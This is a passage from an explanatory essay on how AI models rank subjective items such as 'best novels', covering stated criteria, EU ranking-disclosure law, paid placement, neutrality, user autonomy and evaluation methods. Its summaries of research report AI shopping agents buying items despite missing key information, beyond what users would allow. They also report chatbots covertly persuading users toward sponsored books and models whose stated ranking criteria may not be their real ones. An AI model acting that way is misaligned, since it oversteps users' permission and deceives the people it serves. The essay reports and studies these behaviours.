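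The quality of the questions matters too. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) values a question by how much its answer is expected to improve the result. By this measure, asking whether a reader prefers hardbacks has no value if the answer wouldn't change which books are recommended. The researchers hid details from descriptions of images and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. With a patient user, the trained model recovered 78% of the hidden details, compared with 28% for the untrained one. When neither could ask questions, both recovered about 14%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

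In a test, each of 76 participants saw a picture, described it and answered questions until they wanted to stop. The assistant then generated an image from what it had learned.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 194 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

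The trained model got better results from fewer answers, but its questions were about 21 words longer. Participants may have stopped sooner because they were satisfied or because the long questions tired them, and the study did not measure how demanding they found the task. Across both models, the median participant answered only three of a possible fifteen questions per round.

These participants also had a picture in front of them, so they knew the answers. For someone with no settled view on what makes a novel good, a first list with a stated standard may be a more useful way to find out what they want than a direct question.

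### Unread labels, evasive answers and chosen criteria

Unlike a question, a stated standard needs no response, so users can ignore it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each paragraph of a reply had a button that showed its sources. Participants opened at least one source for 46% of replies when the assistant had asked no questions, and for 37% when it had asked some. Yet 143 of the 180 participants said that they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI.

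A phrase above a list is easier to notice than a source that users must click a button to see, but people can miss things in plain view. Without questions, participants described the planted mistake in only 38% of the faulty replies, although the requirements were on the screen beside the reply. A label is therefore most useful as part of the answer, as in "Ten novels that critics admire for their prose". Users could more easily skip a general notice at the bottom of the page that rankings are subjective, and they would learn nothing about this list from it.

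A model can also state criteria instead of answering. "It depends on what you mean by best" is true, but it gives the user no titles to read and no standard to reject. Long conditional answers can be just as unhelpful. If a model listed ten titles for each of 16 criteria, the user would have to choose among 160 titles. A reply to the novels question should still contain about ten novels, and one sentence is usually enough to state the standard.

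The hardest objection to answer is that somebody still has to choose the criteria. A criterion that sounds neutral can favour one language's literature. Seven of the ten novels listed above for their prose were written in English, perhaps because English-speaking critics judge style most confidently in their own language. A model or its developer could also pick a winner and then look for a criterion that justifies it. For example, a company whose assistant is easy to use but inaccurate could have its model rank assistants by ease of use.

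Stating the criteria makes them easier to challenge, though it doesn't make the choice of criteria neutral. Critics can point out that a ranking of assistants by ease of use ignores accuracy, which is harder to show when the model gives only the order. Developers can reduce the risk of bias by setting the criteria for a type of question before they see which items rank first.

### EU law on ranking

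The European Union already requires some companies to disclose how they rank things. Three provisions matter most here:

| Provision | Who has to disclose | What they have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2019/1150, Article 5 | Online intermediaries, such as marketplaces, and search engines | The main ranking parameters, their relative importance, and any way to pay for a better position |
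| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6a | Online marketplaces | The main parameters that rank offers in a search, and their relative importance |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms that recommend content | The main parameters, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing them |

All three applied in late 2026, but the first, Regulation 2019/1150, may be repealed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law, and its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists the regulation among the laws the package would repeal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Three-way negotiations between the EU institutions come next, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on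 Digital Omnibus*.

SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* reports that the stated reason for the repeal is that newer laws have replaced the regulation. This is doubtful for search engines. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act refers to online platforms, and the other replacement, the Digital Markets Act, covers only companies the Commission designates as gatekeepers. Göhsl (2026) adds in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act takes its definition of a search engine from the regulation the Commission wants to repeal.

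Whether these laws cover chatbots became a more practical question on 31 August 2026, when the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. The threshold is 45 million monthly EU users, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

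The three provisions would apply to ChatGPT in different ways:

- **Article 5** probably applies to its search results, because Regulation 2019/1150 defines a search engine in much the same way as the Digital Services Act. It is less clear that a list of novels written from the model's training, without a web search, counts as a search result.
- **Article 6a** would apply only where consumers can buy from sellers through the chatbot. It could cover "best headphones" with a purchase button, but not a list of great novels.
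- **Article 27** doesn't clearly apply, because the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine and not as an online platform.

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act does cover very large search engines, and requires those that use recommender systems to offer an option that isn't based on profiling. If that requirement applies to ChatGPT's suggestions, users would be entitled to a version of the list that doesn't use what the model has inferred about them.

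Even where the law applies, it requires much less than the stated-criteria default. A company can meet these duties with a general description in its terms or on a public page, and nothing has to appear beside each answer. A user could read that a chatbot considers relevance and quality and still not know why *Middlemarch* came fourth. The company also has to know the main parameters of its rankings before it can disclose them. An online shop with its own ranking formula can list them, but a language model has no such formula for novels, so its developer would have to estimate them from the model's behaviour, much as Freedman and Toni did.

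### Advertising and paid placement

Payment is the criterion users would most want to know about. Suppose two novels score 8.0 and 7.6 by a stated standard, and a model secretly adds 0.5 to the second because its publisher has paid. The second novel moves ahead with 8.1, but the list looks reasonable because both books still fit the standard. Payment is hardest to detect when the items are close in merit and their order is most open to dispute.

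EU consumer law prohibits traders from showing search results for products without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher position.

OpenAI's policy is to sell advertisements but not places in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes a test on the Free and Go plans. Users can avoid the ads by paying for a more expensive plan, and those on the Free plan can also opt out by accepting fewer free messages a day. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as promising that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". He also said that OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers. Under this policy, a publisher could buy an advertisement that appears with a list of novels, but not a place on the list.

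The promise rules out direct payment for a recommendation, but commercial pressure could still affect answers indirectly. A company that earns more from advertisements when people keep chatting has a reason to train its model to prolong conversations, even if no advertiser influences any particular answer. An outsider could test for direct influence by asking the same question many times on plans with and without advertisements and comparing the titles recommended. If an advertiser's books appeared more often on the plans with advertisements, the stated criteria would not fully explain the recommendations. The test would need the same model on both plans, because a paid plan may offer a stronger one.

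## What neutrality and user autonomy require

A model that takes no payment for its recommendations still favours some novels over others, because any list of ten gives ten books an advantage. Whether this is unfair depends on what neutrality means. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Neutral procedure:** the model applies the same rule to every candidate.
- **Neutral effects:** the answer doesn't help some candidates at the expense of others.
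- **Neutral reasons:** the ranking doesn't rely on values that reasonable people dispute.

### Why the three kinds conflict

Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) draws similar distinctions for governments, whose citizens disagree about how to live. He argues that having neutral reasons is not enough. A government could establish the majority's church purely to strengthen its own authority, without judging the religion true, and most people would still call that favouritism. Likewise, a company might list only American novels because those lists get more clicks.

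Requiring policies to have neutral effects is too strict, because almost every policy would fail. Even basic freedoms make dull ways of life less popular, and liberals don't think anyone deserves compensation for that. Patten prefers to require equal treatment. If a town opens a playing field to all teams on the same terms, it treats softball and cricket players equally, even if there are too few cricketers for a match.

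Equal treatment in this sense requires slightly more than a neutral procedure. A rule requiring 10,000 online ratings applies to every novel, but few novels in minor languages could meet it.

| Default | Neutral procedure | Neutral effects | Neutral reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Yes, if one count covers every novel | No: famous novels gain | Partly: the model judges no book's merit, but someone decides whose opinions count |
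| Context | Yes, for any one user | No, though different users' lists help different novels | Yes, if the user stated the taste; no, if the model guessed it |
| Breadth | Yes between categories, no between single novels | No: novels in small categories gain | Partly: no tradition has to be better than another, but someone chooses the categories |
| Stated criteria | Yes | No: novels that do well on the criterion gain | No, but the user can see the criterion and reject it |

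None of the defaults has neutral effects, and it is hard to say what would. Suppose novel X has 9,000 readers, novel Y has 1,000, and a model brings the two novels 1,000 new readers in total. If the new readers divide in proportion, X keeps its 90% share but gains nine times as many readers as Y. If they divide equally, each novel gains 500, but X's share falls to 86%. A company that wanted neutral effects would first have to decide whether to equalise gains or preserve shares, and fans of X and Y would probably disagree.

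### Approximating neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why no model can be fully neutral about politics. Neutrality expresses values such as tolerance. The midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Training data and human raters add biases that nobody knows how to remove completely.

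They therefore propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, three of which resemble defaults for ranking novels. Presenting all reasonable views resembles the breadth default, labelling an answer's bias resembles stating criteria, and mirroring the user's bias is a form of the context default. Each has a trade-off. Presenting every view is fair but can overwhelm the reader, while a label tells people about a bias without removing it. Giving everyone the same answer does well on usefulness, safety, clarity and fairness, but poorly on user control.

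Patten's work suggests a reply to the impossibility argument. He treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, which people can adopt for reasons that are not themselves neutral. His own reason is that everyone should have a fair chance to pursue their own aims, and he accepts that other considerations sometimes outweigh it. On this view, the fact that neutrality rests on tolerance is not an objection to it. Fisher and colleagues themselves accept that neutral reasons may be possible for people who already share such values.

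The argument that silence helps the stronger side gives good reason to doubt that a model's answers can have neutral effects, but it doesn't rule out applying one rule to every novel. A company can reasonably promise a neutral procedure and openness about the values behind it, but it should not promise that its rankings favour nobody.

### Choosing for oneself

Users choose autonomously when they know the relevant options and choose among them by their own standards. An option is relevant if the user would seriously consider it by those standards, so ten novels may be enough, and even a thousand may not help if the user wouldn't consider any of them. The standards don't have to be good. Patten's related idea of self-determination concerns the aims people actually have, so a reader who wants ten forgettable thrillers should be able to get them.

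Autonomy is different from getting what one would have picked anyway. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a reader would choose *Rebecca* from any list, and names only *Rebecca*. The reader gets the same book but hasn't compared it with anything. Another reader, who has only bought thrillers, sees *Pedro Páramo* on a list, likes the description and chooses it. That choice is the reader's own, even though nobody could have predicted it from past purchases.

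The difference is clearer over many choices. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between two pages that a Facebook user already followed, 50 times for each of 1,000 users. The model could hardly make a bad choice, since the user liked both pages. But its choices covered a narrower range of topics than random picks from the same pairs, by 0.31 standard deviations when it had a profile of the user and 0.21 when it knew nothing about them. These are small effects from an old model, but they show how a series of welcome choices can still leave out part of what a person likes.

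The options a model leaves out also matter because people can't choose a book they never consider. Shoppers used to draw up their own short lists, and *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a model now does this for them.

### One name and no discussion

Some users don't want options. If someone writes "Name one great novel, no discussion", a list of ten with an explanation would ignore a clear instruction. The user has left the choice to the model, and "*Middlemarch*" is a good answer. The model should still not choose a title for a reason the user would reject, such as a guess about them based on their name, and it should give another title if asked.

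If a user asks "What is the best novel? One name only", a model that answers with just a title makes too strong a claim. "I'd suggest *Middlemarch*" is almost as short and presents the title as a suggestion.

Products already differ in how they phrase such answers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. Among answers that named a product or brand:

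| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asked the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

"My pick" is a weaker claim than "the best", but it suggests a settled preference, and the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the service, only one or two of the three answers called a product the best.

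### An agent that buys the top item

Suppose a user tells an AI agent, a model that can act on their behalf, to "buy my sister the best novel of the year". The agent ranks the candidates, buys the top one and sends a receipt. The user never sees the list, so they can't notice that the agent ranked novels by prizes when their sister likes comedies.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, argue that a good match doesn't by itself entitle an agent to buy. They name four other considerations:

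- whether the product information settles the user's main concern
- whether the user can return the item
- how the price compares with what the user normally accepts
- whether there is real time pressure

Fifteen people playing shoppers chose how much an agent could do without asking them, and they most often chose "confirm first." The sixteen models tested tended to go further, and sometimes bought an item even after recording that key information was missing. The participants were judging invented situations, so real shoppers might be more or less cautious.

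People also differed in which choices they would let an agent make without asking. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers fairly well, but what it learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels. An agent that may buy someone's clothes without asking therefore shouldn't assume that it may also book their hotels.

Surveys show a similar reluctance. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about 10% would let an agent complete a purchase alone. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the United States, participants' comments favoured letting AI do much of the work while they kept the right to approve it or make the final decision.

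A hidden ranking can also conceal an agent's poor reasons for a purchase. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had three models shop from a page of eight products in random positions. All three favoured the top row but preferred different columns, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents mostly accepted the first offer they received. In many cases, they chose the second or third offer only 0% to 7% of the time.

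Sellers can exploit such habits. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added sentences such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of two matched products, then raised its price until models chose it only half the time. The strongest sentences were worth a premium of about 20%, and a user who saw only the receipt would not have known why they paid it. Most of the models in these three studies are old, so newer ones may behave differently.

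An agent can respect a user's autonomy without asking about every choice. If the user has set a standard and a price limit, and the shop accepts returns, it is reasonable for the agent to buy a paperback without asking first. For a signed first edition that can't be returned, the agent should show the user two or three candidates and explain how it ranked them.

### How strongly first answers steer people

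In behavioural research, a default is an option that takes effect unless a person changes it, such as automatic enrolment in a pension. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Requiring people to opt out rather than opt in raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

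The results varied a great deal. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a clear increase, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a decrease. The effect was larger for consumer choices and when the default seemed to be a recommendation. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that recent research found smaller and less consistent effects. In an organ donation experiment it describes, 82% of people agreed to donate when donating was the default, and 42% agreed when not donating was the default. When people had to choose with no default, 79% agreed, so making donation the default added only three percentage points.

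These figures don't apply directly to a list of novels, because a reader who ignores the list doesn't automatically get a book from it. But a list does look like a recommendation, and that was one of the factors that made defaults more effective.

Research on search results is closer to the novels question. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) recruited more than 80 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half.

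However, *The Power of Rankings* analysed a field experiment at the travel company Expedia and found that position affected which options people clicked on, but not which they bought once they had clicked. A list of ten titles takes seconds to read, so its order probably matters less than the order of a page of search results. Similarly, Matz and colleagues had 348 people choose films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150 items, and found that rearranging the catalogue made almost no difference to how unusual or varied the choices were.

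In the most relevant experiment, 2,012 American readers picked an e-book using a search page or a chatbot (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*). The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
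|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The differences between the two placement conditions, and between persuasion with and without labels, could be due to chance, but persuasion itself had a large effect. It was most successful in conversations where the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly, though the researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally. A model could therefore steer readers without changing its list, by describing one novel warmly and the other nine flatly.

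Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups. People valued a book that a chatbot had pushed on them about as much as one they had found by searching, so a user's satisfaction doesn't prove that the choice was autonomous. The experiment covered one kind of product and a single session, and an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to persuade.

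*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) followed people who had agreed to share their browsing and chatbot conversations. When an assistant recommended a brand that someone had not recently looked at, the chance that they searched for it within a week rose from 2.9% to 7.2%. Searches for brands of the same kind that the assistant did not name rose little, and the order in which it named brands had no reliable effect. Iannelli and Ai work for a company that sells this sort of analysis. They did not assign recommendations at random and could not see purchases.

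These results suggest that whether a novel is included in a list matters more than whether it ranks fourth or fifth, and that the descriptions may matter more than the order.

### One list for a billion people

Suppose again that critics admire 100 novels equally, but a billion people ask for the ten best and all receive the same ten. One user in a hundred reads one of these novels because of the answer, and the readers split evenly among the ten.

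No user has much to complain about, since each received ten excellent suggestions, but each listed novel gains a million readers while the other 90 gain none. If the model instead picked ten of the 100 titles at random for each user, every novel would gain about 100,000 readers and each user would get an equally good list.

To prevent this concentration, the company has to consider all the model's answers together, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues do with "performative power", the average change in people's behaviour that a platform can cause by changing its algorithm. Having the model take more care over each answer wouldn't prevent the concentration, because no single answer makes a noticeable difference to it.

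The concentration also affects autonomy. A reader with a narrow list can normally hear about other novels from friends, but friends who asked the same model will recommend the same ten books.

Some evidence suggests that models have this kind of effect. When GPT-4o chose films, books and podcasts without knowing anything about the person, its choices were more mainstream than people's own by 2.2 standard deviations. Allouah and colleagues found that their shopping agents never chose some brands, and that an update to one Gemini model substantially changed which products it bought. A company could make or end a novel's success this way without intending to.

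Random lists give users different answers, but the procedure is neutral because every list comes from the same lottery. It would not be neutral if the lists differed because of users' names. However, random lists would weaken one benefit of popular novels, which is that people have read the same books. The chance that two of these readers have read the same novel falls from one in ten with a single list to one in a hundred with random lists.

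Small losses of quality also add up. If each of the original ten novels would please 50% of its readers and each of the other 90 would please 48%, random lists would please 180,000 fewer of the ten million readers. Nobody would notice the difference in their own list, but anyone who counts small effects on authors should also count small effects on readers. The case for varying the list is therefore strongest when the novels are about equally good.

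### Ranking peoples, religions and politicians

"Which nation has the smartest people?", "What is the best religion?" and "Who were the best prime ministers?" leave the standard unstated, as the novels question does. A poor list of novels wastes a few evenings, but a ranking of nations, such as the ranking by intelligence that Kerche and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT, could insult millions of people who never asked for it. A model can decline such a question, replace it with a measurable one or answer with criteria.

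Declining is most defensible when a user asks about the worth of a people. No criterion measures that, and offering one would make a prejudice look like a finding. Fisher and colleagues describe refusal as safe, fair and easy to understand, but warn that it can frustrate users and withhold information they need. It can also introduce bias if a model declines to criticise one group but criticises another.

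Substituting a measurable question works best when the user has a practical purpose. A parent who is moving abroad and asks where children are cleverest may want to know where schools teach mathematics well, and international test results can help answer that. The model should say that it has changed the question, because test results also reflect wealth and schooling. Even an accurate substitute can seem to take a side. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and a reply that gives the current share may sound like approval of it.

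When a user asks which religion is best, substituting a measurable criterion usually doesn't help. The number of followers can be counted, but it doesn't show which religion is true or how anyone should live. General criteria are little better, because believers disagree about what a religion is for. A model can decline to rank religions and still describe what they teach. If the user supplies a criterion, such as not requiring belief in a creator god, the model can name Jainism and many forms of Buddhism.

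The case for answering with stated criteria is strongest for politicians, because they ask the public to judge them and refusing to discuss their records would leave voters less informed. A model asked about British prime ministers could rank Winston Churchill highly for wartime leadership and Clement Attlee highly for lasting legislation. People who dislike the welfare state may count that legislation against Attlee, so the model should present lasting legislation as a measure of influence, not of goodness.

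A neutral procedure here uses the same criteria for every party, which can fairly produce different results. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a model should express similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. This goes too far if it means that the model should judge the two men similarly regardless of what they did.

Ranking candidates in a current election calls for more caution, because a model's small influence on each voter adds up, as it does with novels. If a ranking changed the vote of one user in 200, a model with 20 million users in the country would change 100,000 votes. Comparing the candidates' records and policies issue by issue, without an overall order, would still give voters most of what they need to make their own ranking.

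## How to evaluate a default

Developers usually test models by accuracy, the share of answers that match an answer key, or by average preference, how often people choose one model's answer over another's. Both are poor guides to which of the four defaults works for the novels question.

### No single key, no single standard

An answer key works only if correct answers resemble each other. Grading against a single list of ten novels would mark nearly every good answer wrong. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of "Name three cities in Europe", where two perfect replies may have no city in common. When Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers various open-ended questions had, 81% of the ratings were three or more and 35% were more than 20.

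Averaging raters' preferences requires no answer key, but it combines the votes of people who apply different standards. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two replies to "How can I get to campus?" One names two options and their costs, and the other recommends a single option in a few words. Either reply can win by 0.70 to 0.30, depending on how the rubric's criteria are weighted. A majority vote would show which weights are more common among the raters, but not which reply is better.

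People also score the same reply differently on a single criterion. Pan and colleagues used a rule that picks a reply only if it scores higher on at least one criterion and lower on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average of other people's scores.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked AI models separately for each of 115 users of a comparison website. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by another. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users, but noise may explain much of the disagreement. Some users cast only 25 votes, too few to cover the 190 pairs that 20 models form. Comparing rankings from two halves of the same user's votes would show how much of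 the disagreement is noise.

### Adding the missing context

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tried to improve such comparisons by supplying context missing from the questions. They collected 3,580 questions from five datasets used to test models. GPT-4o labelled 19% of them subjective, including "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" For 1,881 questions that needed more context, models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure.

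The researchers then compared pairs of models with and without this context. The table shows how often each model won in one pairing. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who saw the context | People chose GPT-4o | People chose Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model judges chose GPT-4o | Model judges chose Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| The judges | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
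| The judges and both models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

Context changed the winner, but the human result is weaker than it looks. The percentages without context represent 40 wins for Gemini and 33 for GPT-4o, a lead that could easily be due to chance. When the judges saw the context but the models answering did not, people's choices hardly changed, while the model judges reversed their verdict on the same answers. Among people, GPT-4o moved ahead once both models could adapt their answers to the context.

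Context also made judges 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to cite style, length or tone to justify their choices. It significantly raised agreement among model judges for all three pairs of models tested, but among human judges for only one pair.

These models are now old, but later work on health advice found a similar problem. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that evaluators who know nothing about the user in effect judge answers for an average person and miss risks to vulnerable people. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), about a quarter of real conversations that seemed low-risk became high-risk once the evaluation included the user's health history. A list of novels is much less dangerous, but an evaluator who doesn't know that the reader is twelve could still mistake *Ulysses* for a good suggestion.

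*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* describes a method that would suit rankings well. The researchers started with complete requests, removed details such as the period or the user's preferences, and scored the resulting answers against the complete requests. Removing a single key detail could significantly lower the scores, but the citations remained about as accurate, so checking the facts would not have revealed the problem.

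### Comparing a popular list with a survey

The popularity default is meant to match what people would name, so an evaluator can check it with a survey. The evaluator has to specify the population, such as adults in Britain who finished a novel in the past year, and let respondents write in titles themselves.

It is better to score the model's list by how many survey mentions its titles received than by how many titles it shares with the survey's top ten, because tenth and eleventh place may differ by a single mention. If the survey's top ten received 2,000 mentions in total and the model's ten received 1,700, the model scores 85%. Scoring the same list against surveys in India and Nigeria would show whose favourites it most closely matches.

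A score of 85% means little without a baseline. If the ten most-rated novels on Goodreads score 90%, the model does worse than a simple count of ratings. The score of a second sample from the same population gives a realistic upper limit, since two groups of British readers won't produce identical lists.

Having AI models play the survey's respondents might save money, but simulated readers can't replace real ones here because they may share the tastes of the model under test. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 AI models as simulated survey respondents, and a simple statistical model fitted to the real answers beat them all. That comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI models, since a version of the statistical model fitted to other respondents only roughly matched the best of them.

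### Two users who differ in one respect

To test the context default, an evaluator can invent two users who differ in one respect and ask the same question for both. Some differences should change the list and others should not:

- **Name:** one user is called Emily and the other Mei. The lists should be the same.
- **Reader:** one wants novels for themselves and the other for a twelve-year-old. The lists should differ.
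- **Purpose:** both love thrillers, but one is packing for a holiday and the other is writing a syllabus. Only the first list should favour thrillers.

Because lists vary even for the same user, the evaluator needs many lists for each user. Let W be the average number of titles shared by two lists for the same user, and B the average number shared by two lists for different users. The effect of changing the user is W − B. If W is 8.5 and B is 8.4 for Emily and Mei, the name made almost no difference. If W is 8.5 and B is 3 for the adult and the child, changing the reader replaced an average of 5.5 titles.

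A large effect could still make the list worse, so the evaluator should show both lists, unlabelled, to people who have the trait and ask which one suits them.

*PairPref* has a useful scoring rule for such pairs. A model gets credit only if it handles both situations correctly, so one that always or never uses its memory scores zero.

Multiple-choice tests would miss much of the problem. Even when a model had chosen the right ready-made replies for a pair, it still used the preference in both of its own answers 72% to 92% of the time.

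*PairPref* excludes answers that cover both possibilities, such as "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company." A test of defaults should keep them, because the best reply to a lecturer, for example, may be one list for the students and a shorter one for the lecturer.

### Coverage and the effective number of answers

Evaluating breadth requires measuring both how many good answers a model ever gives and how evenly it gives them. The first is coverage of a reference set, which evaluators should measure both for default answers and under persistent questioning, as Kirsten and colleagues did. In their most extreme case, the default answers were only about 1% as diverse as those given under persistent questioning. Such a model can give many more answers than it does by default, so changing the instructions could help. If persistent questioning also produces few titles, the model may not have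 learned about enough novels.

Coverage counts a novel that appears once in 100 runs the same as one that appears every time. The effective number of answers takes frequency into account. If pᵢ is the share of runs that give answer i, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The effective number is e^H, the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. Suppose a model names its top novel in 100 separate chats, choosing *Don Quixote* 90 times and *Middlemarch* 10 times. Then:

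H = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and e^0.325 = 1.38.

| Top picks in 100 runs | Different novels | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 90 for one, 10 for another | 2 | 1.38 |
| 96 for one, 1 each for four others | 5 | 1.25 |
| 20 each for five | 5 | 5 |

The second and third models both named five novels, but nearly all users of the second would get the same one.

The measure also works for whole lists if pᵢ is a novel's share of all 1,000 places in the 100 lists. A model that always gives the same ten titles scores 10, and one that uses 100 titles equally often scores 100. An evaluator can also measure the breadth of a single answer by applying the formula to the categories in its list. A list with seven novels in English and one each in French, Russian and Spanish scores 2.6 effective languages.

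The number of runs limits how high the effective number can be. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the same entropy formula and gives a maximum entropy of about 1.609 (ln 5), so its effective number could never exceed 5. Fixed data formats make replies easier for software to count, but *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that they also make answers less varied, so the test should use the format that users see.

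A model that invented titles at random would have a very high effective number, so evaluators should first remove titles that don't exist or that no informed reader would defend. High variety can also just mean that a model is inconsistent. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which asked 105 models to name things such as a cheese, separately measured how much each model's answers differed from other models' answers and how much they varied between runs. A model that always answers "gouda" when the others answer "cheddar" adds to the variety the public sees, even though its own answer never changes.

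### Swapping the criterion

If a model says that it ranked novels by influence, changing the criterion should change the ranking. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics for such cases, between the preferences people state and those their choices reveal. The test has four steps:

1. Ask for the ten best novels many times, and note the criterion that the model states. Suppose it is influence.
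2. In new chats, ask for the ten most influential novels. These lists should resemble the original ones about as closely as the originals resemble each other.
3. Ask for the ten best-written novels. These lists should differ more.
4. Have literary scholars check whether the novels that moved up really are better written, without telling them which list each novel came from.

A failure at step 2 suggests that the label was wrong and the model originally ranked by something else, such as fame. A failure at step 3 is harder to interpret because the most influential novels might also be the best written, though the scholars' judgments can settle whether they are.

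Motger and colleagues ran part of this test with phone apps. Naming a criterion changed a model's lists more than repeating the request did, but they did not systematically check whether the newly listed apps met the criterion. Without that check, a model could pass the first three steps by replacing famous novels with obscure ones whenever the prompt contained the word "craft".

### What happens to the user

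A list could pass all of these tests without helping anyone, so an evaluation should also follow the people who receive it.

Satisfaction is more informative when measured after the user has read the book. Salvi and colleagues asked people right after they chose a book whether they had felt in control and whether the book was a good fit. A follow-up a month later could use the Decision Regret Scale, a validated set of five questions that *Would I regret being different?* (2025) used for an imagined decision at work. The follow-up should include people who never opened the book. Otherwise, a default that recommends very demanding novels could score very well because only enthusiasts would read far enough to rate them.

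Users should also be able to say what criterion the list was ranked by. The evaluator can hide the list and ask, "What made these novels the best, according to the answer?" Someone who saw the stated-criteria version should be able to answer "their influence". For someone who saw a bare list, the accurate reply is that the answer didn't include a criterion. If many people confidently reply that critics chose the novels, they have formed a false belief from the list.

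To test whether users will overrule a list, the evaluator can plant a mistake, such as a 700-page novel in a list for a book club that wants short ones. If users accept more faulty lists, that does not necessarily mean they are worse at spotting mistakes. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, clarifying questions led people to accept more faulty replies, but hardly changed how well they told good replies from bad. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty replies was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

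People sometimes accept a paragraph even after noticing a mistake in it. Those who later said they had noticed the specific mistake still accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing.

### Checking a written rule

A company that writes its default down as a rule can test whether its model follows the rule. *SpecEval* automates this. A test maker takes one rule and writes prompts for situations where it would matter. The candidate model answers the prompts, and a judge decides whether each answer complies. The researchers kept 20 prompts for each of 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and tested 16 models.

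The main measure takes the rules, the candidate and the judge from the same company, because a model should at least meet its maker's standards when its maker's judge applies them. Anthropic's models scored 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method matters more now than the scores.
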